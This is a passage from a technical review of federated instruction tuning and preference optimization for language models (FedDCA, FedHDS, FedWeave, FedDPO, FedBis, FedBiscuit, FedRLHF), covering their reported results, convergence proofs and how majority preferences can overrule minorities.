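| None (untuned model) | – | 23.3 | – | 70.6 |
| Private data only | 0.787 | 47.5 | 0.699 | 68.4 |
| Plus random public data | 0.865 | 47.4 | 0.794 | 71.3 |
| Plus public data chosen by LESS | 0.835 | 43.1 | 0.774 | 71.0 |
| Plus public data nearest to each client's own | 0.897 | 50.9 | 0.883 | 72.2 |
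| Plus public data chosen by FedDCA | 0.932 | 52.5 | 0.935 | 74.5 |

The paper reports gains of up to 29.19%, which matches the 29-point difference in math between FedDCA and the untuned model. Plain FedAvg on private data had already gained 24 of those points, and FedDCA added 5 more. FedDCA scored only 1.6 points higher than the simpler approach of giving each client the public data nearest to its own.

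In medicine, the scores in the table always rise with coverage. Coverage predicts scores less well in math, where adding random public data raised coverage without improving the score. LESS, which selects examples by comparing their gradients, had higher coverage than private data alone but scored 4 points lower. Coverage is probably one of several factors, including the quality of the added examples. Clients also received ten public instructions for every private one, and the comparison has no model trained only on public data, so it is hard to tell how much the private data still contributed.

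### Training on a few representative examples

FedDCA adds data, but Qin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, got good results by throwing nearly all of it away. They reason that a client with one or two kinds of task holds many similar examples, and that training on all of them makes its model overfit to those tasks. Their method, FedHDS, selects a small subset at the start of each round:

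1. Each client runs its examples through the current model and compresses the internal activations for each example into two numbers.
2. It groups examples with similar numbers and sends the server the centre of each group.
3. The server groups the centres it has received, so that similar groups from different clients end up together, and selects one centre from each cluster.
4. The clients train only on the example nearest to each selected centre.

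In the hardest test, Qin and colleagues gave each of 738 clients one task from Natural Instructions and scored the shared model on 119 tasks that no client had. With a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, FedIT reached a Rouge-L of 28.1 using all the data, while FedHDS reached 32.3 using 0.15% of it. Across six combinations of model and data split, the relative gain averaged 10.7%. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same tasks took about 11 hours instead of more than 8 days.

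Most of FedHDS's improvement over FedIT seems to come from training on less data rather than from how the data is selected. When clients picked 2% of their examples at random, the LLaMA model scored 31.2, about three quarters of the way from FedIT's score to FedHDS's. The smaller model's loss curves also support this. FedIT's loss on the unseen tasks soon stopped falling while its training loss kept going down, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Clients might get a similar benefit from keeping all their data and taking fewer local steps. Still, FedHDS needed far less data than random selection did, and it sets the amount automatically.

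Qin and colleagues evaluated only on held-out tasks. A hospital that mainly cares about replies to its own patients has more reason to keep all its examples. Qin and colleagues also point out that FedHDS ignores the quality of examples, so it can select a representative from a group of bad ones.

### Several tasks inside one client

A hospital's data may include patient letters, billing codes and research summaries. Its update is then a compromise before it even reaches the server. Salehi and colleagues work this out for a simple case, a linear adapter trained with squared error on fixed features. If a fraction $\alpha_{im}$ of client $i$'s data comes from task $m$, and $\theta_m^*$ is the best parameter setting for that task alone, then the best single setting for the client is

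$$\theta_i^* = \sum_m \alpha_{im}\, \theta_m^*$$

Suppose the best value of some parameter is 0 for letters and 1 for billing codes, and 70% of the hospital's data is letters. Training takes the parameter to 0.3, which is wrong for both. Averaging the parameter across hospitals with different mixes gives another value between 0 and 1, so the server never recovers the two best values. The derivation assumes that the features have the same second moments in every task. A language model can often tell the tasks apart by their instructions, so the compromise should harm its performance less.

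*FedWeave* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the compromise by training several LoRA adapters, called experts, for different kinds of instruction. Each client groups its examples by similarity, without task labels, and briefly trains a trial adapter on each group. The server compares the trial adapters, and groups whose adapters changed in similar ways share an expert, even if they belong to different clients. A small network called a router learns to pick the expert for each input.

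The server averages the experts and the router differently. For each expert, it weights clients by how many examples they hold in the matching groups, so a client with many billing codes but few letters has little effect on the expert for letters. The router has to compare experts across all kinds of instruction, so each client trains one router on all its groups in turn and sends back a single update.

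Duan and colleagues tested FedWeave on text editing, grade-school math, tweet sentiment and science questions, divided unevenly among 20 clients. With Llama-3.2-3B, its average score was 0.587, compared with 0.567 for FedIT, the best rival method. With Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.516, compared with 0.484. FedWeave helped most on science questions with both models, while FedIT scored slightly higher on text editing with Llama.

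These gains are modest, and they disappeared with a clustering method that failed to recover the four tasks. The Llama score fell to 0.568, level with FedIT's single adapter. Training a separate copy of the router on each group lowered it to 0.558. FedWeave's default clustering put about 95% of examples in a group that matched their task, but math problems and tweets are easy to tell apart. The instructions inside a real hospital would probably overlap more.

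Talasso and colleagues' own method, FedRouter, also trains an adapter for each kind of task, but it sends each input to the adapter with the nearest group centre instead of training a router. When every client held all four of their tasks, FedRouter scored 0.566 and FedIT scored 0.560. This difference is well within the variation between runs. A version that trained every adapter in every round reached 0.575 but needed more computation and communication.

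Separating tasks also gives the server more information about each client. FedWeave's server receives a signature from every group's trial adapter, and Duan and colleagues have not yet protected these signatures with secure aggregation or differential privacy. A hospital that joined would reveal roughly how many kinds of work it does and which other clients do the same kinds. FedHDS and FedDCA reveal similar information through their group centres, though Qin and colleagues report that FedHDS still works well with moderate noise added to its centres.

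## Direct preference optimization across clients

Ye and colleagues proposed federated direct preference optimization (FedDPO) to train on clients' preference pairs without collecting them in one place. It is FedAvg with the DPO loss instead of the instruction-tuning loss.

### A round of FedDPO

Every client starts with the same instruction-tuned model and keeps it frozen. This is the reference model for all clients, and training changes only a LoRA adapter added to it. A round then runs as follows:

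1. The server sends the shared adapter to the clients it has selected.
2. Each client takes a batch of its own preference pairs and computes the probability of every response twice, with the adapter and without it, which gives the log-ratios in the DPO loss.
3. The client adjusts the adapter to reduce this loss and repeats the process with new batches, for ten steps in Ye and colleagues' experiments.
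4. The client returns the adapter, and the server averages the adapters it receives, weighting each by the client's number of pairs.

Clients do not need to store a second model, because switching off the adapter gives back the reference model.

The reference model stays fixed across rounds. If clients replaced it with the latest shared model each round, the loss would only limit how far the policy moves within one round, and many small moves could add up to a large drift. If each client had its own reference model, the losses would pull the shared policy towards different models.

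Ye and colleagues chose DPO over reinforcement learning for two reasons. RLHF would require two stages of federated training, one for the reward model and another for the policy. Its instability is also a bigger problem in federated training, because a failed run is harder to debug or restart when it involves many clients. Guo and colleagues make much the same case, though they think recent improvements in reinforcement learning could make a federated version practical. However, FedDPO did poorly as a baseline in Wu and colleagues' tests of their rival method, FedBiscuit.

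### Two experiments with five clients

Ye and colleagues started from an "uncensored" model with 7 billion parameters, which could follow instructions but had not been trained on human preferences. They divided each dataset among five clients, two of which trained in each of 100 rounds.

The first dataset, UltraFeedback, has about 62,000 instructions, each with four responses from different language models and GPT-4's scores for them. The researchers treated the highest-scoring response as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. The second, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, has about 161,000 pairs of replies, from which people chose the more helpful or less harmful one.

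| Method | MT-Bench after UltraFeedback (out of 10) | MT-Bench after HH-RLHF (out of 10) | Harmful prompts refused after HH-RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.05 | 4.05 | 15.6 |
| Local | 4.35 | 4.10 | 31.4 |
| FedAvg | 4.52 | 4.20 | 39.0 |
| FedProx | 4.46 | 4.12 | 19.2 |
| SCAFFOLD | 4.16 | 4.22 | 44.8 |
| FedAvgM | 4.39 | 4.22 | 42.9 |

The refusal rates on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, are the best evidence that federated training helped. The FedAvg model refused about 40 more prompts than the local model, a difference unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of prompts. On a second harmlessness test with only 58 questions, FedAvg beat local training by one question.

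The gains in helpfulness are less certain. After training on UltraFeedback, FedAvg scored 0.17 points higher than local training on MT-Bench, about half the gap between the best and worst federated methods. SCAFFOLD scored below local training on MT-Bench, and FedProx scored below it on another set of open-ended questions. Ye and colleagues reported these results but also wrote, incorrectly, that every federated algorithm beat local training on all five measures in this experiment.

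The federated models also had more training. In 1,000 steps with batches of 32, the local model went through about 32,000 pairs, or 2.6 passes over one client's share of UltraFeedback. With two clients working at a time, the federation went through twice as many, or roughly one pass over the whole dataset. Access to more fresh pairs is a benefit of joining, but the federation also used twice the computation.

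FedProx barely improved on the starting model's refusal rate, so a client would have got a safer model by training on its own. Ye and colleagues suggest that FedProx's penalty for moving away from the shared model slowed learning. This seems plausible, since a model that complies with most harmful requests has to change a lot before it refuses them.

### Why these clients could hardly disagree

Ye and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback split as IID, meaning every client's pairs came from the same distribution. GPT-4 was the only judge, so all five clients' labels reflect the same preferences. The people who labelled HH-RLHF surely disagreed at times, but if the split is random, each client gets the same mixture of annotators. Local training then pushes every client's adapter in roughly the same direction, and averaging the adapters does little harm.

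The tests could not have detected much disagreement among clients. MT-Bench scores come from one judge model, so they can rise even as a client who prefers short answers becomes less satisfied with the model.

For FedLLM-Bench, Ye and colleagues used preference pairs from 747 real users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots, with an average of 13 pairs per user. FedDPO with FedAvg raised the first-turn MT-Bench score from 3.96 to 4.44, while local training on two randomly chosen users' data gave an average of 4.12. Most users tended to choose the longer response, but how often varied.

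Some of this variation is probably chance. If a user prefers longer answers 60% of the time, the observed share over 13 pairs could easily range from 46% to 74%. The users also wrote their own prompts, so users who chose differently might still agree about the same pair. The main limitation is that the researchers scored the models on shared benchmarks rather than on each user's held-out choices, so we cannot tell whether users who like short answers got a better model. In the OpenFedLLM paper, Ye and colleagues list differing preferences as an open problem and suggest training separate models for groups of clients with similar values.

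DPO may not be the best loss for these users. In *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Spadea and Seneviratne (2025) compared DPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only single responses marked good or bad. They split each Chatbot Arena pair into two such examples. KTO scored higher than DPO on all three tests with all seven averaging algorithms. With FedAvg, for instance, switching from DPO to KTO raised the score on one set of open-ended questions from 8.03 to 8.51 and refusals of harmful prompts from 12.5% to 15.8%. These 21 wins share data and test prompts, so they are not independent, but the consistency is still encouraging.

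Spadea and Seneviratne also shuffled the examples among clients, so that the good and bad responses to a prompt could end up on different clients. KTO trained on the shuffled data still beat DPO trained on the original pairs in 20 of 21 comparisons. DPO cannot use the shuffled data, since a client needs both responses to compute the loss. This makes KTO attractive for phone users, who are more likely to tap a thumbs-up than to compare two answers.

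### When FedDPO converges

Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, gives the first convergence analysis of FedDPO. The training objective is the weighted average of the clients' DPO losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is client $i$'s share of the preference pairs. The analysis assumes that:

- gradients change smoothly, at a rate of at most $L$ as the parameters move;
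- each client's batches give the right gradient on average, with variance at most $\zeta^2$;
- the clients' gradients differ from the average gradient by at most $\kappa^2$ in mean square, so $\kappa^2$ is zero when all clients would change the model in the same way.

Jiang also derives formulas for $L$ and $\zeta^2$ by assuming, for simplicity, that the policy is a softmax over a linear function of fixed features. Both quantities grow in proportion to response length, so longer responses require smaller steps. Transformers do not satisfy this assumption about the policy, but Jiang argues that the rest of the analysis carries over to other sufficiently smooth models.

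Suppose $S$ of $N$ clients take part in each of $R$ rounds and perform $E$ local steps of size $\eta$. Let $G$ be the expected squared length of the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$, averaged over the rounds, and let $D$ be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible average loss. For small enough steps, Jiang's theorem gives the bound

$$G \;\le\; \frac{2D}{\eta E R} + \frac{8\eta L\zeta^2}{S} + 16E\,(\eta L\kappa)^2 + \frac{16\,(\eta L E\zeta)^2}{S}$$

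$G$ approaches zero as training settles at a point where no small change to the model would reduce the average loss. The terms on the right are:

- **Unfinished training.** This term shrinks as the total amount of local training, $\eta E R$, grows.
- **Batch noise.** Averaging over more clients reduces it.
- **Client drift.** During local training each client moves towards its own optimum, and it moves further when $E$ is larger. This is where differences between clients enter.
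- **Noise built up over local steps.** It grows with the square of $E$.

Going from three local steps to six halves the first term, doubles the drift term and quadruples the last term. Partial participation adds noise and also reduces the largest step size the theorem allows, which is proportional to $S/N$. If 5 of 100 clients participate each round, the limit is a twentieth of what the theorem allows when all 100 do, though Jiang gives a separate result for full participation.

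However, the proof does not support the drift term as printed. Jiang derives a term of $2\kappa^2$, which does not depend on the step size, then replaces it with terms that shrink with $\eta$, on the grounds that this is valid when $\eta$ is small. But as $\eta$ shrinks, the new terms approach zero while $2\kappa^2$ stays constant, so the replacement is invalid. The derivation supports a weaker result, in which differences between clients leave an error that smaller steps cannot remove. Analyses of FedAvg for other losses do obtain a drift term that vanishes with the step size, so a better proof could probably establish something close to the theorem.

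Jiang also claims that no algorithm can avoid an error of order $E\kappa^2/S$. The argument uses two equal groups of clients, with losses $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-\alpha)^2$ and $\frac{1}{2}(\theta+\alpha)^2$. In this example, if every client takes part and there is no noise, FedAvg exactly reaches the minimum of the average loss, however many local steps the clients take. An error of the claimed kind arises only when the server samples only some of the clients, and even then it shrinks with the step size.

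The analysis also covers clients that start from an outdated shared model, as a phone might after a day offline, by adding a penalty that grows with the delay. A second extension removes the server and lets clients average with their neighbours in a network. For five clients connected in a line, the terms for noise and client differences are about four times as large as when every client is connected to every other.

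### Tests of the theory

Jiang's experiments used DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, and five clients with 120 preference pairs each. The pairs came from HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which contains Reddit answers ranked by votes. Training ran for 80 rounds.

On SHP, the final gradient measure was about 0.87 with one local step per round, 0.10 with three and 0.04 with six. It fell because more local steps meant more training in the same number of rounds. The step size of 0.0001 makes the drift term negligible, so the experiment did not test how much local steps harm training when clients differ.

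The measure also fell as more clients took part in each round, from 0.56 with one client to 0.29 with three and 0.10 with five. Jiang interprets these figures as linear in $1/S$, as the noise term predicts, but the slope between three and five clients is more than three times the slope between one and three. On HH-RLHF, five clients did no better than three (0.67 and 0.65).

A small gradient is also weak evidence of a good model. With three local steps, each client went through its 120 pairs about eight times. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, so the gradient also shrinks when a model has memorised its training pairs. Jiang reports gradients and training losses but no accuracy on unseen pairs. The clients' pairs came from separate slices of one dataset. These slices may differ in topic, but nothing in the design made clients prefer opposite answers.

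### Converging to a bad compromise

Even a perfect convergence proof would show only that training minimises the average loss. In Jiang's example, one group wants $\theta = \alpha$ and the other $\theta = -\alpha$. The average loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, which neither group wants, but this point fully satisfies the convergence criterion because the gradient there is zero.

Suppose two clients with equal weight compare the same two responses and choose opposite ones. The average DPO loss is lowest when the policy keeps the reference model's relative odds for the two responses, so training leaves the model's preference between them unchanged and neither client benefits.

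Even a small majority can strongly skew the trained policy. If 60% of the weight favours the first response, minimizing the loss multiplies its odds relative to the second by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$, which is about 58 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the two responses were equally likely under the reference model, the trained policy would choose the majority's response 98% of the time when choosing between them. FedAvg gives more weight to clients with more data, so the majority is counted in pairs rather than people, and one very active user can outvote several occasional ones.

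Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, note that training a single shared policy conflicts with clients' differing preferences. Their method, pFedDPO, personalizes part of the model for each client, as does the similarly named FedPDPO.

### Pairs that another model wrote

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the usual DPO set-up, in which the reference model generates both responses and someone then compares them. In all the FedDPO experiments above, the responses came instead from other language models or from Reddit users. Real clients would often have responses from other sources too. For example, a phone may hold answers from last year's assistant, and a hospital may hold replies that its clinicians wrote.

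Jiang points out that this does not bias the gradient, because the loss on a recorded pair does not depend on who wrote it. But the resulting policy can still be poor if the pairs do not cover the kinds of response it tends to generate.

Training can reduce the loss without changing what the model writes. Suppose the reference model is a trillion times less likely to write the preferred response than one of its typical answers. If training makes that response a million times more likely, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the policy already implies an 80% chance of the recorded choice, and the gradient for this pair has shrunk. But the response is still a million times less likely than a typical answer, so users will almost never see it. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, calls it mathematically impossible to learn responses that the reference model would never generate.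 This is true only of responses with a probability of exactly zero, which language models hardly ever assign, but the practical difficulty is similar.

DPO can also raise the probability of text that appears in no preference pair. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that this can happen to the model's own most likely answer, even when that answer is wrong. A client whose pairs contain only other models' answers has no chance to mark that answer as rejected.

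The result of DPO can also depend on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy too simple to represent their true rewards. Depending on these frequencies, DPO moves the policy in the right direction, in the wrong direction or not at all, even with unlimited data. A small adapter also has limited capacity, so in a federation the result could depend on which comparisons the most active clients made.

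Still, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that training on the model's own responses does not always work, and that the diversity and quality of the responses also matter. A hospital should therefore not throw away good replies just because its clinicians, rather than the model, wrote them.

One remedy is to start with supervised training on the preferred responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) mentions this as a common recommendation when another model generated those responses. In a federation, the clients could run some rounds of instruction tuning on their preferred responses and then use the resulting shared model as the reference model for FedDPO. This makes the preferred responses more likely before DPO starts, but it requires extra rounds.

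Alternatively, clients could collect new preference pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that generating new responses throughout training requires frequent judgments from a person or a reward model, and describes generating one batch before training as a compromise. With this compromise, each client would run the starting model on its own prompts and ask its user to compare the answers. Phone users might agree to do this once, but probably not in every round.

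## Reward models trained across clients

A reward model can judge new responses every round in place of phone users, who would soon tire of the task. After training on preference pairs, it can compare any two responses, including ones the policy has just generated.

Clients can jointly train a preference model, which the server then uses to train the policy on its own machines. Alternatively, each client can train the policy against its own reward, and the server averages the resulting policies without having a preference model. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes FedBis and FedBiscuit as combining clients' preference models, and FedRLHF as combining their policies.

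Clients that jointly train a reward model don't have to train the policy, which would require each of them to store it, generate responses with it and run reinforcement learning. A phone could therefore help train a small reward model for a policy too large to fit on the phone.

### FedBis

Wu and colleagues built FedBis around a binary selector, a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and answers "A" or "B". Training runs as follows:

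1. Each client builds preference pairs from its user's own questions. A language model writes two responses to each question, and the user picks one.
2. The client enters every pair twice, once with the preferred response first and once with it second, so that the selector cannot do well by favouring a position.
3. The clients train the selector to predict the choices, and the server combines their selectors with FedAvg. The experiments used 500 rounds.
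4. The server takes prompts of its own and has the policy write several responses to each. Four responses make six pairs.
5. The selector picks the better response in each pair, and the server trains the policy on these labels with ordinary DPO.

Clients take no part in the last two steps. The policy learns from its own responses, which avoids the problems with pairs that another model wrote. But the selector has to judge the server's prompts, which may be quite unlike the ones it was trained on.

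Wu and colleagues chose a selector over an ordinary reward model to save computation. A reward model scores the two responses separately and must keep both calculations in memory until it compares them, whereas a selector processes both at once. But a selector's choices, unlike scores, might not form a consistent ranking. It could pick A over B, B over C and C over A, and no policy can satisfy all three labels. The server also shows each pair to the selector in only one order, so any position bias that remains after training ends up in the labels.

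### FedBiscuit

A single selector has to average over clients whose preferences differ. The policy may also learn to exploit the selector's flaws, which is known as reward hacking. To reduce both problems, FedBiscuit trains several selectors (three or five in the experiments) and combines their votes.

Each selector first gets 50 rounds of ordinary FedBis training with randomly drawn clients. All selectors start from the same model, so they differ at this stage only because they happened to train on different clients. The server then groups the clients, and repeats this every 50 or 100 rounds:

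1. The server sends all the selectors to every client.
2. Each client measures every selector's loss on preference pairs that it has kept out of training, and reports the losses.
3. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss.
4. If a cluster is too large, the server moves the surplus clients to their next-best selectors, until cluster sizes differ by at most one.

Each client trains only its own cluster's selector until the next regrouping. At the end, the server labels each of its response pairs by majority vote.

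The clusters are equal in size because a selector with few clients would be poorly trained but would still have a full vote. Equal sizes make sense for reducing labelling errors, but real preference groups may differ in size.

The argument about reward hacking is weaker here than for RLHF. The policy trains on a fixed set of pairs that the starting model generated, so it cannot keep searching for responses that exploit the selectors' errors. Voting among selectors can still correct a single selector's mistakes.

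### Summaries judged by 53 annotators

Wu and colleagues first used about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, treating each of the 53 annotators as a client. One annotator had made a single comparison and another had made 12,985. Five clients trained in each round.

Auto-J, a language model trained to judge responses, then compared each policy's summaries of 6,553 new posts with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of posts on which the policy won:

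| Method | Selector | Gemma-2B policy | LLaMA-2-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned (no preference training) | – | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| FedAvg (instruction tuning) | – | 28.7 | 28.2 |
| FedDPO | – | 49.0 | 77.0 |
| FedBis | Qwen-2 (0.5B) | 86.7 | 89.6 |
| FedBis | Gemma (2B) | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| FedBis | LLaMA-2 (7B) | 82.6 | 91.9 |
| FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | Qwen-2 (0.5B) | 78.5 | 83.3 |
| FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | Gemma (2B) | 83.8 | 91.3 |
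| FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | LLaMA-2 (7B) | 81.9 | 90.8 |

Every version of FedBis and FedBiscuit beat the untuned model, by margins far too large to be explained by the choice of posts. Clients don't seem to need a large selector. The best selector for Gemma-2B was the smallest, with half a billion parameters, and a Qwen-2 selector three times its size did worse (82.5%).

It is less clear whether the annotators would prefer the new summaries. The researchers did not test the policies on the annotators' choices, and Auto-J may judge summaries differently than the annotators would. The FedAvg baseline was trained to imitate the summaries that annotators preferred, yet its win rate fell below 30%.

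In one published example, the post to be summarised is about a boy who changes a light bulb for an old man and gets a 50p coin. The FedAvg model summarises it in two short sentences. The FedBis model's summary is longer and adds that the boy's help made the man smile, which the post never mentions. The summaries from the untuned and FedDPO models break off in mid-sentence, apparently because of the 80-token limit. If such cut-offs are common, some of FedBis's gain in Auto-J's ratings may come from finishing within the limit.

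### Why FedDPO did worse

On LLaMA-2-7B, FedDPO's win rate was 77.0%, compared with 76.8% for the untuned model, so Wu and colleagues are wrong to write that every baseline's win rate dropped by at least 20%. On Gemma-2B, FedDPO's win rate did drop, from 67.3% to 49.0%.

Their explanation is that FedDPO trains on summaries unlike the policy's own, which gives the model unclear guidance on how to improve what it writes. FedBis avoids this because the policy writes both responses in every pair. The explanation is plausible because training with DPO on other models' responses is known to be difficult.

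However, the explanation doesn't fit all the results. LLaMA-2-7B trained on the same annotators' pairs without getting worse. In a second test, on question answering, Reddit users had written the paired answers, yet FedDPO scored slightly higher than the untuned model with both policies. Unfamiliar responses alone therefore can't cause a collapse, though they may explain why FedDPO gained so little.

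FedBis also differs from FedDPO in that it runs DPO on the server, without averaging policies, and uses different prompts. One could separate these effects by running DPO centrally on the annotators' pairs, or by running FedDPO on pairs that the policy wrote. Wu and colleagues did neither, so we don't know how much of the advantage comes from having a judge.

### Question answering with 200 clients

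The question-answering test used about 261,000 pairs of Reddit answers from SHP, the dataset that Jiang also used. The pairs were split among 200 clients, each with questions mostly from a few of 18 topics. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's answers, and each policy's score was its win rate, corrected for length.

| Method | Gemma-2B (%) | LLaMA-2-7B (%) |
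|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| FedDPO | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| FedBis | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.1 to 5.3 |
| FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 3.7 to 4.1 | 5.0 to 5.6 |
| FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 3.8 to 4.0 | 4.8 to 5.4 |

The ranges cover three ways of producing the server's pairs. The reported uncertainties are between 0.2 and 0.4 points, so the improvement on Gemma-2B looks real. The improvement on LLaMA-2-7B may not be real, because the best result is only 0.8 points above the untuned model and is the best of nine variants.

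Wu and colleagues conclude that FedBis is better for summarization and FedBiscuit for question answering. In their view, grouping the summarization annotators brought little benefit because the annotators had met from time to time to reach a consensus.

I would not put much weight on this conclusion.

With a Gemma selector, FedBiscuit also beat FedBis in summarization, by 6.5 points on one policy and 5.1 on the other. The question-answering test used only Gemma selectors, so the type of selector could explain the pattern just as well as the type of task. In question answering, the two methods differed by less than 0.8 points when they used the same server prompts, and FedBis had the best Gemma-2B result.

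Two question-answering clients with the same pair of answers would also have had the same label, because Reddit votes determined every label. How much the annotators of the summarization data disagreed is disputed. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses 34 of those annotators as an example of genuinely different preferences.

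FedBiscuit may have trained its selectors too little. Training five clients in each of 500 rounds gives 2,500 local sessions. FedBis uses them all to train one selector, while FedBiscuit divides them, leaving about 830 each for three selectors or 500 each for five. In summarization, five selectors did worse than three in every comparison.

The averaging rule could make this worse. After the warm-up, FedBiscuit updates selector $u$ by

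$$\phi_u \leftarrow \Big(1 - \sum_{m} p_m\Big)\,\phi_u + \sum_{m} p_m\,\phi_u^m$$

where $\phi_u^m$ is client $m$'s newly trained version, the sums cover the clients that trained selector $u$ in that round, and the weights $p_m$ add up to one over all 53 clients. With five clients spread over three selectors, the weights in a round add up to about 0.03 on average. Each selector then moves only about 3% of the way towards its clients' new versions, whereas FedBis moves all the way on average. At this rate, the 350 rounds after the warm-up would amount to about 11 full ones. A higher learning rate on the server could make up for this, and the algorithm does list one as a setting. But if the experiments followed the rule as printed, the three selectors had little chance to specialise.

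### How a vote can overrule a minority

Suppose 20 of 30 clients prefer detailed answers and 10 prefer brief ones, and FedBiscuit sorts them perfectly by preference into three clusters of 10. Two selectors are then trained to pick detailed answers and one to pick brief ones. Whenever they disagree, the detailed answer wins two votes to one, so the server's labels are the same as if the 10 clients who prefer brief answers had never joined.

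Voting can be even harsher on a minority than averaging. With FedDPO, a group with a third of the weight limits how far the policy moves. At $\beta = 0.1$, the average loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the detailed answer by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, which is already lopsided. After a vote, all the labels favor the detailed answer, so the loss keeps falling however large the odds become.

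A smaller minority may not even get a selector that reflects its preference. If only four clients prefer brief answers, the equal-size rule puts at least six others in their cluster, and the selector will probably learn to favour detail. Poor clustering can also help a minority. If 12 clients prefer brief answers and the server splits them evenly between two clusters of 10, they have a six-to-four majority in both and could win the vote.

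Grouping clients can therefore produce selectors that fit each group's preferences better, but training one policy on their majority vote discards much of that information. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) criticises both FedBiscuit and FedDPO for imposing a consensus that does not exist.

### Judges that stay with the clients

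Clients could also keep their reward models private and send only scores. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, each client trains a reward model on its own preference pairs and does not share it. When the server requests a score for a response, the client takes its model's score, subtracts the mean of the model's scores on the client's training data, and divides by their standard deviation. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, for example, a score of 7 becomes 1. This puts the scores of separately trained reward models on a common scale. A jointly trained router selects the reward models best suited to each input.

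Clients can use different kinds of reward model in this design because the server never averages them. However, the clients have to be available to score responses while the policy trains, which is easier for a hospital than for a phone. *Federated Agent Optimization* suggests a less demanding version, in which a language model on the server generates a reward function or a written rubric. Each client checks it against private outcomes and returns only a score.

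### FedRLHF

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, do without a shared judge altogether. Client $k$ rewards each action of the policy, which for a language model is the choice of the next token, by

$$R_k = \lambda H_k + R_k^0$$

Here $H_k$ is the feedback from that client's user, $\lambda$ sets the weight of that feedback, and $R_k^0$ is an ordinary task reward, such as one for fluent text.

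The server combines the policies with FedAvg, giving every client equal weight. In each local step, a client generates responses with its copy of the policy, collects feedback on them, computes the rewards and updates the policy to increase them. The feedback never leaves the client, but the algorithm needs new feedback at every local step. A person could hardly provide it that often, so in practice a local reward model has to do so.

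The shared policy maximises the average of the clients' expected total rewards. If two clients give opposite feedback, $H_1 = -H_2$, and otherwise face the same task, their feedback cancels and only the task reward remains. FedRLHF therefore has the same difficulty as FedDPO when clients disagree.

### What the convergence theorem establishes

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average expected total reward, $\theta^*$ the best parameters, $\theta_0$ the starting ones and $\bar\theta$ the average of the shared parameters over $T$ rounds with $K$ clients. Fan and colleagues' theorem gives the bound

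$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta^*) - J(\bar\theta)\big] \le \frac{L}{\mu T}\big(J(\theta^*) - J(\theta_0)\big) + \frac{G^2+\sigma^2}{2\mu K} + \frac{L}{\mu}\lambda H_{\max}$$

$L$ limits how quickly gradients change, $G$ limits their size, $\sigma^2$ limits their noise, and $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible feedback value. The constant $\mu$ comes from the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only when the policy is close to optimal, so training cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is strong for reinforcement learning.

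The first term shrinks with more rounds and the second with more clients. The third shrinks with neither, and Fan and colleagues interpret it as the effect of human feedback on convergence. But $J$ already includes the feedback, so following the feedback is not an error. In the proof, they subtract $\lambda H_{\max}$ from each round's guaranteed progress as a "worst-case adjustment", without deriving it. This weakens the guarantee without making it false, so the term does not show that feedback slows training.

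The second term has a more serious problem. The proof omits a term for how far the clients' policies drift during local training, treating it as negligible for small steps. But the proof uses a step size of $1/(L\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the number of local steps, and at this size the omitted term need not be small. The omitted term also does not shrink as more clients join, so the theorem does not establish that adding clients removes the error caused by their differences.

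### Experiments with simulated feedback

In the first experiment, ten clients trained a small network, not a language model, to predict whether a user would give a film at least four stars. Each client represented one user of the MovieLens film-rating site. A program simulated the feedback by comparing predictions with the user's real ratings, plus some noise. It reported whether a prediction was too high, too low or about right, and which of two films the user preferred.

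Over five rounds, average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7%. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which describes it as a weighted average of the clients' accuracies but reports final-round accuracies of 55.5% to 75.3%, all below that average.

Fan and colleagues also measured how well the predicted ranking of films matched each user's own, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.61 across clients. The typical client's correlation improved during training, but at least one user got a nearly useless ranking. Fan and colleagues didn't compare these results with local training, so we can't tell whether that user would have got a better ranking that way.

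The second experiment trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI with about 125 million parameters, to write film reviews. Five clients held about 10,000 reviews each. Their reward combined a sentiment classifier's score with a measure of fluency:

$$R_k = \lambda_k R_{\text{sentiment}} + (1-\lambda_k) R_k^0$$

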